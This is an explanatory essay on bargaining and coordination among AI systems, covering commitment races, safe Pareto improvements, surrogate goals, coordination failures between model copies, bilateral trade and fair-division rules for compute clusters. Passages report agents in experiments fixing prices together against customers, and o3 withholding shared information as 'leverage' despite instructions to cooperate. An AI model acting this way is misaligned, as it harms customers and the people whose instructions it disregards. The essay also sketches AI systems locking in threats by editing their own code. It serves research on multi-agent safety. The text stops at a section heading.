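Accurate beliefs don't solve the problem either. In one equilibrium, each system commits 75% of the time, so they clash in 56% of cases and get an average of 27.5 units each. They would get 50 each if both waited. In other equilibria, only one system commits, but each would prefer to be that one.

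### Why foresight can make each side hurry

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents could end up racing to make binding commitments before others do. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves.

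Whether A commits "first" depends mainly on how much it knows about B's commitments when it makes its own, not on timing. If A can predict, just by reasoning, that B will demand 80, A is in the same position as if B had already shown that it was locked in, and A's best reply is to take 20. So the better A is at predicting B, the more it may lose by thinking about B before it commits. This gives A a reason to commit early, when it knows least and is most likely to choose badly.

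In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war. They disagree about fairness no more than A and B did earlier, but neither can revise its commitment.

Kokotajlo argues that even clever systems may not foresee this in time, because each gains by committing sooner. They would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but some may commit before they are wise enough to do it well.

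Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. But people can't easily bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't commit to it. An AI system might be able to commit to a threat by editing its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against, and so have less to fear from making threats.

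Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, and his argument is mainly about future systems that can modify themselves. Today an agent's owner usually makes the commitments, for instance by limiting what the agent may sign, and can quickly undo them.

### What happens before the bargaining starts

Systems may have more options than committing and waiting. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, describes a longer process:

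1. Before bargaining, each system can commit to some limit on how it will bargain, open or close a channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. It can do these things in any order.
2. This phase ends when each system has committed to a single program and both know which programs those are.
3. The programs then bargain by reporting their demands and what they will do if they can't agree.
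4. If the demands are compatible, the systems divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each does what its program said it would.

The programs can be conditional. For example, A's program might demand all 100 units if it can prove that B's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than 50. Commitments can also be partial. A could publish principles of fairness that limit any program it chooses later, and decide the details once it knows more.

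Conditional programs do not necessarily prevent clashes, even if B can read A's program before choosing its own. A can anticipate this and write a program that demands 80 units from any system that looked first and 50 from any other, because a system that looks is probably planning to adapt.

B then gets only 20 units if it looks. If it locks in a demand for 50 without looking, it gets 50 if A's program is compatible and 10 if it isn't. Not looking is better for B if it thinks the chance of compatibility is above 25%. B has the same problem if its program lowers its demand after a clash, because A can demand more from programs that do this.

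B might also close its channel on purpose. Suppose it wants to use a sophisticated program that it can't yet prove to A. In the meantime, A might commit to a high demand, hoping B will see it and give way. If B can show that its channel is closed, A has less reason to do this. But A may close its own channel too, and then each could lock in a high demand without knowing about the other's.

DiGiovanni's model doesn't assume that the systems reach a Nash equilibrium, which is what standard bargaining theory would look for. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a follow-up from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, explains why. To reach an equilibrium, the systems would need accurate beliefs about each other's programs, but each has a reason to avoid the information that would make its beliefs accurate. Past behaviour is an uncertain guide because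 earlier deals may have had lower stakes and the other system may have changed its views since. The follow-up concludes that good reasoning does not guarantee compatible demands, but not that conflict is inevitable.

The model leaves out reputation, because only two systems interact at a time. Reputation could increase or reduce conflict, since a system known for backing down invites high demands, while one known for causing clashes may lose partners. The model also assumes that systems have no private information and make only credible commitments, so the clashes it describes don't depend on bluffing.

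### When one side is better at committing or checking

If A can visibly commit to a demand and B cannot, A can demand 89 units, and B will accept the remaining 11 because its fallback is 10.

If both systems can bind themselves but only A can check the other's commitments, A may do worse, because it has to take B's commitments into account while B can ignore A's. B's ignorance is also dangerous, because if A has committed, B may mistake the commitment for a bluff and hold out. DiGiovanni leaves open whether one system could force another to check its commitments. A stronger system that could do this would regain its advantage.

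The speed of verification also matters, because an AI system benefits from committing quickly only if the other system can find out quickly. In a research agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done. Both may commit before either learns of the other's demand. If system A commits in a second but system B needs a minute to check, B can make an incompatible commitment during that minute.

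Better verification tools would not necessarily prevent conflict. They would make cooperative promises easier to believe, but *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that they might also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

### Keeping the demands but avoiding the fight

If A and B can't be sure of making compatible demands, they could still agree to make a clash less destructive. Take the contest in which A would win with a probability of 0.8 and each side would lose 10 units, so that fighting is worth 70 units to A and 10 to B. The systems could agree in advance to make the same demands they would have made anyway, but to settle any clash by drawing lots for the cluster, with an 80% chance for A, instead of fighting.

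| Demands | Result without the agreement | Result with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 85, B accepts 15 | 85, 15 | 85, 15 |
| A demands 70, B demands 30 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| A demands 85, B demands 30 | 70, 10 | 80, 20 on average |

This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the parties will act that leaves none of them worse off than the original way of acting would have, whatever its outcome. A and B don't have to predict how the bargaining will go or agree on what is fair. Both gain 10 units on average if their demands clash, and nothing changes if they don't. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

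*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with an example. Two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission it trusts. Each commission can send an army to claim the desert or hold back, and if both send armies, the result is a devastating war. The governments therefore tell their commissions to send only a leader when they would have sent an army, and to treat a meeting of two leaders as being as bad as war. The commissions should then make the same demands as before, but a clash no longer does any damage.

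This assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each government must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving a matching one. Otherwise, a country that still sent its army could take the desert.

An outsider such as the cluster's operator might use similar reasoning to choose rules for the systems. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study how an outsider could tell that one game is better than another without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

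### Surrogate goals

The commissions had to treat a meeting as a disaster, although their governments didn't mind it. An AI agent's owner can protect against threats in the same way, by giving the agent a *surrogate goal*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 as before, but Bob loses nothing.

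If the agent treats both threats exactly alike, Alice has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising. But this would make a real conflict more likely if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal.

The researchers tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step method in which a model first checks for a money-burning threat, then rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the conversation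 in which the model responds doesn't include the original, harmless threat. If it did, the model might be less inclined to give in.

A surrogate goal shouldn't make an agent waste effort saving banknotes when there is no threat. The researchers tested this in 1,216 scenarios where an agent could prevent money from being burned but nobody was using the burning as a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

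These results show that an owner can get an agent to respond in the right way, at least when its only options are to give in or refuse. They don't show that an opponent would switch to the harmless threat, which is what would protect Bob. Alice would first have to believe that the agent had the surrogate goal. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old, and newer ones might do better with a prompt alone.

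### When would each side agree to this?

The agreement to draw lots is safe only if the demands stay the same. Like Yudkowsky's procedure, it may lead B to ask for more. A clash is now worth 20 units to B instead of 10, so B might refuse the 15 units it would otherwise have accepted. A would then get 80 units on average, instead of the 85 it would have got without the agreement.

A should therefore join only if B's demands don't depend on whether A joins, a condition the Center on Long-Term Risk calls *participation independence*. The Center is also considering a stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, under which B must demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that A would not join. Suppose B demands 30 units whether or not A joins, but only because it expected A to join. If it had known that A would not join, it would have demanded 15. B then meets the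 first condition but not the second.

It is not yet clear whether the stricter condition is necessary. If it is, an owner would need to give its system a surrogate goal before anyone decides what to demand, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose from a clash.

A also has to consider that B might respond to A's willingness to join the agreement by staying out and bargaining harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* proves that each side will prefer to be open to such an agreement if it is certain that the other won't punish it for being open. One argument for this belief is that if A offers the draw only to systems that don't raise their demands, B would lose the draw by raising its demand. But B might follow a cruder rule, such as demanding more from every system that uses these agreements. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists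 this as an open objection.

The proof also assumes that each system can verify what the other would have demanded in different circumstances. A surrogate goal might make this easier, because B's partners might only need to check that its goal had changed. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements that need only commitments others can check afterwards.

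#### Choosing between improvements

Even if both systems would rather split the resource than fight, they may want different splits. A could propose 84–16, and B could propose 74–26. Either split would give both systems more than the 70 and 10 units they would get from fighting, but if each insists on its own proposal, they fight anyway.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a system can avoid this by accepting whichever efficient improvement the other side asks for. B would still get 16 units instead of 10. But if A knows B will do this, A can ask for nearly everything the agreement saves.

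*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* offers a partial solution. Each program announces which fallback outcomes it would accept, and the programs choose one that they all accept. In the paper's example, two people's AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Each person has a favourite time, worth 3 to them and 1 to the other person. A third time is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite, they can still fall back on the third time. This doesn't reward stubbornness, because each person gets only 1, the same as by giving in.

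Under the paper's assumptions about beliefs, each side can always expect at least the worst payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, but is not guaranteed more. In the idle cluster example, the guarantee adds nothing, because a system gets about 10 units whether it gives in completely or clashes. The guarantee is valuable when conflict is much worse than surrender, as a war between very powerful systems could be. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the published procedure needs a correction, because the procedure offers the fallback even to systems that have started to bargain harder.

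The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced systems to use safe improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, if B's program demands 50 units and ignores everything else, it can't agree to draw lots. A developer could also accidentally rule out surrogate goals with a blanket ban on an AI system changing its own values.

### Could capable systems simply refuse to give in?

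Some people think commitment races would be rare because capable systems would refuse to reward early commitments. Suppose B will never accept a demand that A has backed with an early commitment. If A knows this, it expects 10 units from committing to 80 and 50 from not committing, so it doesn't commit. On this view, A gains nothing from being able to move first, because B follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned what A had done. Decision theorists call this being *updateless*.

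This makes some sense. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas making an ordinary bargain gives nobody a reason to harm you.

But the policy deters A only if A expects it. If A thinks that B will refuse with probability *r*, committing to 80 is worth 80 − 70*r* units to A, compared with 50 for not committing, so A is deterred only if *r* is above about 43%. If A thinks that only 30% of systems refuse, it will commit, and a B that refuses will get 10 units when it could have had 20. The first systems to adopt the policy may therefore lose units unless they can show others that they follow it. By the earlier rule for unfair offers, B can accept A's demand slightly less than 57% of the time and still deter A, as long as A knows this.

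A can also adopt the mirror image of this policy and never lower its demand in response to another system's refusal. DiGiovanni argues that an updateless system still has an incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on the other side's. If A originally believed that most systems give in, its best plan then was to demand 80, and an updateless A will keep to that plan even after it meets a B that won't give in.

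*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now argues only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

A comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* shows how that could work. Two systems each demand 51 units out of 100. Each cuts the other down to 49, then destroys another half unit of the other's share for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 units, because 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47. The rule helps only when the demands add up to only slightly more than the total, since it would leave each system with 20 units if both demanded 60, and with nothing if both demanded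 80.

#### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

A system that refuses threats also has to recognise them. One common test is whether the other side would carry out the act even if doing so couldn't influence anyone. If it would, the act is not a threat. For example, a bank that warns it will repossess a house unless the borrower pays is not making a threat by this test, because it would repossess the house anyway to get its money back. A borrower who treated the warning as a threat and ignored it would lose the house. Similarly, if A had a fallback of 60 units, it would turn down 50 simply because it had something better.

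With a fallback of 10, A loses 40 units by turning down an even split, and would do so only to get a larger share. By this test, A is making a threat. But so is B when it refuses 20 units and falls back on 10, because it also gives up units to influence the other side. The test can't be used to identify the aggressor without a standard for what each should get. If B counts any demand above 50 as a threat and A sincerely considers 60 fair, both can refuse all threats and still leave the cluster idle.

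Refusal is more promising against plain extortion, such as when A threatens to crash B's jobs unless B hands over 20 units. A gains nothing from the crash itself, so both sides can recognise the threat as extortion. Such threats might become rare among systems that can predict each other well. Disputes over how to divide a surplus are harder to prevent by refusing, because each side can see its own early commitment as a defence against the other's.

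A system could combine the two approaches by refusing extortion and agreeing in advance to draw lots when demands clash. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that, unlike a surrogate goal, a commitment to refuse every threat makes the threatener worse off. The threatener therefore has less reason to resist a surrogate goal. A surrogate goal would also limit the damage if a refusal took the threatener by surprise.

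## Which coordination problems remain when every system computes correctly?

Many of these clashes happen because each system has to choose before it knows what the other will do. In many games, more computing power does not solve this, because several different choices are consistent with perfect reasoning, and even a perfect reasoner cannot work out which of them another perfect reasoner will make.

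One example is the demand game described earlier, in which A and B each name a share without seeing the other's. Any exact split that gives both at least their fallback is an equilibrium. If neither has a fallback, both get nothing when their demands total more than 100 units, and there are 101 of these equilibria in whole units, from 0–100 to 100–0.

Thinking harder about the other system doesn't narrow down the possible divisions. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. A considers B equally likely to demand 40, 50 or 60 units. On average, A would get 40 units by asking for 40, about 33 by asking for 50, and 20 by asking for 60, so it asks for 40. If B reasons the same way, it also asks for 40, and 20 units go to waste. If A had foreseen this, it would have asked for 60. But B would have done the same, and both would have got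 nothing.

Two systems can fail to coordinate even when they have only two options. Suppose A and B must run a joint job at the same time, either at midnight or at dawn. Midnight is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, and dawn is worth 1 to A and 2 to B. The job fails if they choose different times. Both choosing midnight and both choosing dawn are equilibria, but A prefers the first and B prefers the second.

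In a third equilibrium, each system chooses at random. A will randomise only if both times are worth the same to it. If B chooses midnight with probability *q*, A expects 2*q* from midnight and 1 − *q* from dawn, and these are equal when *q* is 1/3. The same calculation for B shows that A must choose dawn with probability 1/3. Each system therefore picks its own favourite two thirds of the time. Both choose midnight with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and both choose dawn equally often, so they match only 4 times in 9. Each gets 2/3 on average, which is less than the 1 it would get by giving in to the other.

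The systems would do much better with a coin flip that both can see. If they choose midnight on heads and dawn on tails, they always match and each gets 1.5 on average. Neither gains by going against the coin, because they would then choose different times. But the payoffs don't determine whether they should use a coin, or which side should mean midnight.

### Focal points

People often solve such problems by settling on a focal point, the option that stands out. In the demand game, 50–50 is no more rational than 51–49, but it stands out because it is the only exact split that would stay the same if A and B swapped places. Each system can therefore expect the other to notice it and to expect the same in return.

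This works less well between unequal systems. With the original fallbacks of 30 units for A and 10 for B, at least three splits might seem obvious.

| What the systems notice | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|
| The total, which they halve | 50 | 50 |
| The surplus, which they halve | 60 | 40 |
| The fallbacks, which they divide in proportion to | 75 | 25 |

If A demands 60 and B demands 50, their demands exceed the total by only 10 units, but they lose the whole surplus of 60. They may still agree about what is fair. A might accept 50–50 and ask for 60 only because it thought B would expect it to. The more ways two systems differ, the more splits could stand out, and separately trained systems may not notice the same ones.

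### When copies collide

Two copies of one model should easily agree on a focal point, because the same options tend to stand out to both. This similarity causes trouble when they need to make different choices. If each copy needs one of two free servers, both may choose the first, collide, switch to the second and collide again.

Anthropic found several examples of these coordination problems in its multi-agent experiments. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, agents managing job queues for a system with limited capacity had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million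 requests, or about one in 20,000.

Communication did not always help. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, so they earned far less than they would have by all cooperating.

These cases are striking, but they don't show how often agents behave this way. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different makers. It still expects agents in the same situation to act more alike than people would.

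Similarity can also help agents coordinate when outsiders would prefer that they didn't. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods bought at the same wholesale price, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. Theory predicts that in a single round, identical sellers will undercut each other until the price is close to wholesale. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

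Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because fierce competition also produces them, though at a low level. The important measure for customers is how far prices stay above wholesale. But the board shows how little agents may need to coordinate. Every seller can copy the same public price, whereas agents in the job-queue experiment had no signal for when it was their turn.

#### Why predicting a copy doesn't help

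In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can avoid collisions by predicting each other. Pairs of agents had to collect eight targets in ten steps without exchanging messages. Some targets counted only if one agent chose them alone, and others only if both chose them at the same time. The agents were copies of a fairly small open model, and each had a public label, "Leader" or "Follower". The table shows how often a pair collected all eight targets.

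| Method | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Choosing what stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Predicting the other agent | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Predicting each other made the agents better at going to different targets but worse at meeting at the same one. An agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning. If it takes the blue ball because it expects the copy to take the red one, the copy may also take the blue ball. Predictions were about 90% accurate when the agents had to take targets together, which they could mostly do without predicting, but only about 30% accurate when they had to divide the targets.

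Agents that choose in the same way also face a mathematical limit, however intelligent they are. If both agents choose independently from eight targets with the same probabilities, they choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. The limit falls to 5/6 with six targets left, 3/4 with four, and 1/2 with two. The chance of getting through all four steps without a collision is at most 27%. To do better, the agents need something that tells them apart.

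Yuan and colleagues propose that each agent reason about the shared situation rather than about the other agent. The agent works out whether each target needs one agent or both, divides the work in a way that a copy of itself would also choose, and takes the part that matches its label. For example, the Leader might take the first ball on the list and the Follower the second.

This method needs labels that tell the agents apart to work reliably. When the agents always gave their most likely answer, those with identical descriptions divided the targets in only 0.7% of episodes. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and "Leader" and "Follower" to 100%. Adding randomness raised the success of agents with identical descriptions to at most 13%. But a label only helps an agent that works out how to use it. In one of the three scenarios, labeled agents that used plain reasoning never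 divided all the targets.

The method also depends on both agents choosing the same order. When they saw one shared list, they followed its order in 94% of decisions. When one agent saw a rearranged list and both knew the orders might differ, they sorted the targets by name in 62–65% of decisions, which each could do alone. Success with both kinds of target then fell to 81–83%.

Yuan and colleagues also tried the method in GovSim, a simulation of shared fisheries and pastures, without letting the agents talk. The resource lasted for an average of 85% of the twelve rounds, compared with 32% for agents that predicted each other. Symmetry can make even restraint difficult. In a version with 100 agents, the sustainable share was half a unit each, but agents could take only whole units. The resource could survive only if half the agents took one unit and the other half took none, and nothing about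 their situations determined which agents should take none.

The agents collecting targets shared a goal, so it did not matter which of them was the Leader. In the game with midnight and dawn, a rule that both systems choose the Leader's preferred time would get them to choose the same time. But the Leader would get 2 and the Follower 1, so each would want to be the Leader.

### Failing to help when help is free

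Agents can also fail to coordinate when the best plan is obvious and requires no sacrifice. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model. Each agent always had two tasks, each of which needed four of these pieces. Agents could request pieces and send copies for free, and a public directory showed who had what. All were told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

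The researchers compared the models with a simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted tasks immediately. It completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out whether the models failed for lack of ability or lack of willingness, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. An agent mainly had to send what others asked for when requests were automatic, and only had to ask for the right pieces and finish its tasks when replies were.

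| Model | Unaided | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The cause differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the information others needed but was bad at asking for information and finishing tasks, so its problem was mostly ability. GPT-4.1-mini was bad at all three. o3 did nearly perfectly when replies were automatic, so it understood the tasks, but it did badly when it had to supply information itself.

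o3's private reasoning suggests that it chose to withhold information. About 39% of its recorded thoughts explicitly mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. When the researchers gave agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they sent, o3's output nearly tripled.

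Yadav and colleagues also put o3-mini among the models that withheld information, but the evidence for this is weaker. Unaided, it truthfully answered 95% of the requests it received, and it completed far fewer tasks when requests were automatic. Perhaps it couldn't handle so many requests at once. GPT-5-mini answered only 45% of requests, but a short list of instructions, including one to send information to whoever asked for it, doubled its output. The bonus improved its output less, so GPT-5-mini may not have understood what cooperation required.

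The bonus could matter so much because, without it, an agent that cares only about its own revenue gets the same amount whether it sends information or not. Universal helping and universal withholding are then both equilibria, and correct calculation doesn't favour either. Even a tiny bonus for sending information breaks the tie. An agent that actually pursued the group's revenue, as its instructions required, would have preferred to send the information without a bonus.

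All eight models date from 2025, so these results may not hold for current ones. Eight models are also too few to show that capability is unrelated to cooperation, although o3 did much worse than the smaller model in its family.

### What computation can't find out

So far, each system could have information about the other's gains. Now suppose B offers to sell A a night on its rented machines. The night is worth between $0 and $100 to A and costs B an amount in the same range. Every amount is equally likely, and each system has access only to its own amount. Even with perfect reasoning, A can't deduce B's actual cost from these odds, and B has a reason to exaggerate it.

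Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in such cases no bargaining procedure can have all of the following properties:

- The trade happens whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and never when it is lower.
- Each side does best by reporting its value or cost honestly if the other does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
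- No outsider has to add money.

The theorem assumes a risk-neutral buyer and a risk-neutral seller whose private values are independent. Every value within each side's range must be possible, and the two ranges must overlap.

The theorem covers haggling as well as formal reports. Any bargaining procedure can be replaced by a broker who asks each side for its true value and then plays that side's best strategy for that value. Neither side gains by lying to the broker, because the broker would then play a strategy that is no better for that side's true value. Any result that rational bargainers can reach by bluffing is therefore also possible with honest reports, so the theorem only needs to be proved for honest reports.

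Getting honest reports requires a subsidy. Suppose the broker charges A what B reports as its cost, and pays B what A reports as its value. Neither can get a better price by lying. But if A's value is $80 and B's cost is $30, A pays $30 and B gets $80, so somebody else has to supply $50. Averaged over all possible pairs, including those that don't trade, the shortfall is about $16.67, which equals the entire average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

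Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when A's value exceeds B's cost by at least $25, a quarter of the range. A simple game achieves this. Each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if A's price is at least as high as B's. In the best equilibrium, A bids two thirds of its value plus $8.33, and B asks for two thirds of its cost plus $25. If A's value is $80 and B's cost is $40, A bids $61.67, B asks for $51.67 and they trade at $56.67. If A's value is $60 instead, it bids $48.33, which is below B's price, and they miss a trade worth $20.

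According to *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015), such traders make a deal about 28% of the time, although a deal would benefit both sides 50% of the time. They miss the least valuable trades, so they still capture about 84% of the possible gains. They lose the other 16% even though each system is already bidding as well as it can.

Worse reasoners can do better. Crawford considers traders who assume that the other side names a price at random. They bargain too hard, trade only when the gap is at least $50, and capture half of the possible gains. Traders who assume that they face someone of that kind expect a tough opponent, so they bargain more gently. Two of them trade whenever the gap is at least $16.67 and capture about 93%. But if one knew how the other reasoned, it would gain by bidding more aggressively, so better reasoning would push them back towards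 the 84%.

The size of the loss depends on the probabilities involved. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases can secure barely more than that. Previously, the worst case was known only to be between about 32% and 74% of the possible gains.

There would be no loss if A's value were always above $60 and B's cost always below $40, because they could trade at $50 every time. The loss also shrinks towards zero with many buyers and sellers, according to research that *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews. AI systems might also avoid the loss through disclosure, since B could perhaps prove its cost by opening its accounts. But this would weaken B's position, and disclosure mostly reduced the gains in the auctions run by Erdogan and colleagues.

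### What talking and conventions can solve

When agents share a goal, communication should be enough to coordinate them. Hammond and colleagues explain that one agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the others have no reason not to follow. Even copies can divide work this way. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to find software vulnerabilities, and they learned to specialise in different kinds of vulnerability.

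Agents still have to share the facts that others lack. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts that only one of them knew favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. This problem seems likely to fade as models improve.

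Conventions are necessary when agents have no time to talk, as when two self-driving cars must pull over to the same side for an ambulance. Conventions also help when agents can talk but want different things. If only A could speak in the midnight and dawn game, one announcement would be enough to coordinate, but A would announce midnight, its favourite. If both can speak, each may announce its favourite and stick to it, as with the incompatible commitments in the last section. A convention of tossing a coin would prevent this.

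| Problem | Is talking enough? | Is talking plus a shared convention enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with one goal choose the same job | Yes | Yes |
| Two cars must choose a side at once | No, there is no time | Yes |
| Midnight or dawn | Not if both insist | Yes, if both accept the coin |
| Different splits stand out to unequal systems | Not if both insist | Yes, if both accept the same rule |
| Prisoner's dilemma played once | No, promises aren't binding | No, breaking the convention pays |
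| Trade with private values | No, bluffing pays | No, some good trades still fail |

In the last two rows, an agent gains by breaking the convention even when everyone else follows it. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore requires enforcement, and the trade requires either money from outside or proof of the private values.

A convention can still simplify bargaining over private values. If A and B always trade at $50 or not at all, neither has reason to bluff, and they capture 75% of the possible gains. That is less than the 84% they could get by naming prices, but they don't have to guess each other's strategy. A price of $50 suits them because their ranges are the same. If A's value could be as high as $200, B would want a higher price, and they would have to bargain over the convention itself.

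## Which rules would divide resources fairly among unequal AI systems?

If A and B would only end up bargaining over the convention itself, whoever runs the resource could impose one. The cluster's operator then needs some way to judge whether a rule is fair. Researchers who study fair division often use these tests:

- A division is *envy-free* if no party would rather have another's share than its own.
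- A division among *n* parties is *proportional* if each does at least as well as it would with an *n*th of everything.
- A rule is *truthful* if no party can gain by misreporting its needs, whatever the others report.

With only one resource, an equal split passes all three tests. But a real cluster supplies several resources. Suppose it has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. If each system gets half of everything and can run fractions of a task, A runs 2.25 tasks and B runs 1.5. This split also passes all three tests but leaves A with 2.25 processors it can't use and B with 7.5 GB of spare memory.

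### Equalising the largest shares

Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed a less wasteful rule for computing clusters. It starts from each party's *dominant resource*, the one of which its tasks use the largest fraction. One of A's tasks uses 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. One of B's tasks uses 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. The rule gives both parties an equal share of their dominant resources, and makes that share as large as possible. If A runs *y* tasks and B runs *z*, then:

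2*y*/9 = *z*/3  and  *y* + 3*z* = 9

The second equation holds because the processors run out first. The solution is three tasks for A and two for B. A gets 12 of the 18 GB and B gets 6 of the 9 processors, two thirds in each case.

Both systems do better than under the equal split, and neither would gain by swapping shares, since A could run only half a task with B's share and B could run only one with A's. Lying about their needs doesn't help. If A claimed to need two processors per task, it would get 4.5 processors and 9 GB, enough for only 2.25 of its real tasks. The rule is also Pareto-efficient, because neither system can use the remaining 4 GB without more processors.

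An economist might prefer a market with equal budgets, in which each system starts with half of every resource and they trade at prices that balance supply and demand. Here one processor would trade for 18 GB. System A would sell about 0.4 processors for 7.4 GB, and nothing would go to waste.

| Rule | Tasks A can run | Tasks B can run |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each resource | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Equal dominant shares | 3 | 2 |
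| Market with equal budgets | 4.09 | 1.64 |
| Same market, after B lies | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The market is envy-free and proportional, but not truthful. In the last row, B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1. This makes memory seem scarcer and triples its price. B sells memory, so it ends up with more processors. Under the dominant-share rule, the same lie would gain B nothing. In slides for a conference talk, Ghodsi and colleagues describe similar tricks by real users. One company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so some users ran pointless loops.

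If neither system has a fallback, equal dominant shares give the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and the market gives the Nash split, so choosing between the two rules repeats the earlier dispute over those splits. Neither rule rewards a system for negotiating better or for being able to seize the cluster.

This protection can reduce the total benefit. In *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) measured each party's benefit by how much of its dominant resource it could use. With *m* resources, the dominant-share rule sometimes achieves only about 1/*m* of the highest possible total. They proved that every rule that is envy-free, proportional or truthful has this weakness, so an operator that wants the highest total must be willing to give up all three properties.

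When tasks can't be split and there is room for only one, giving it to A makes B envious, and giving it to nobody is wasteful. Parkes and colleagues designed a rule for whole tasks that is efficient and proportional and limits envy to a single task. Systems can gain by misreporting their needs under this rule, and the same paper proves that this is true of any rule with those properties.

### When a claimant can copy itself

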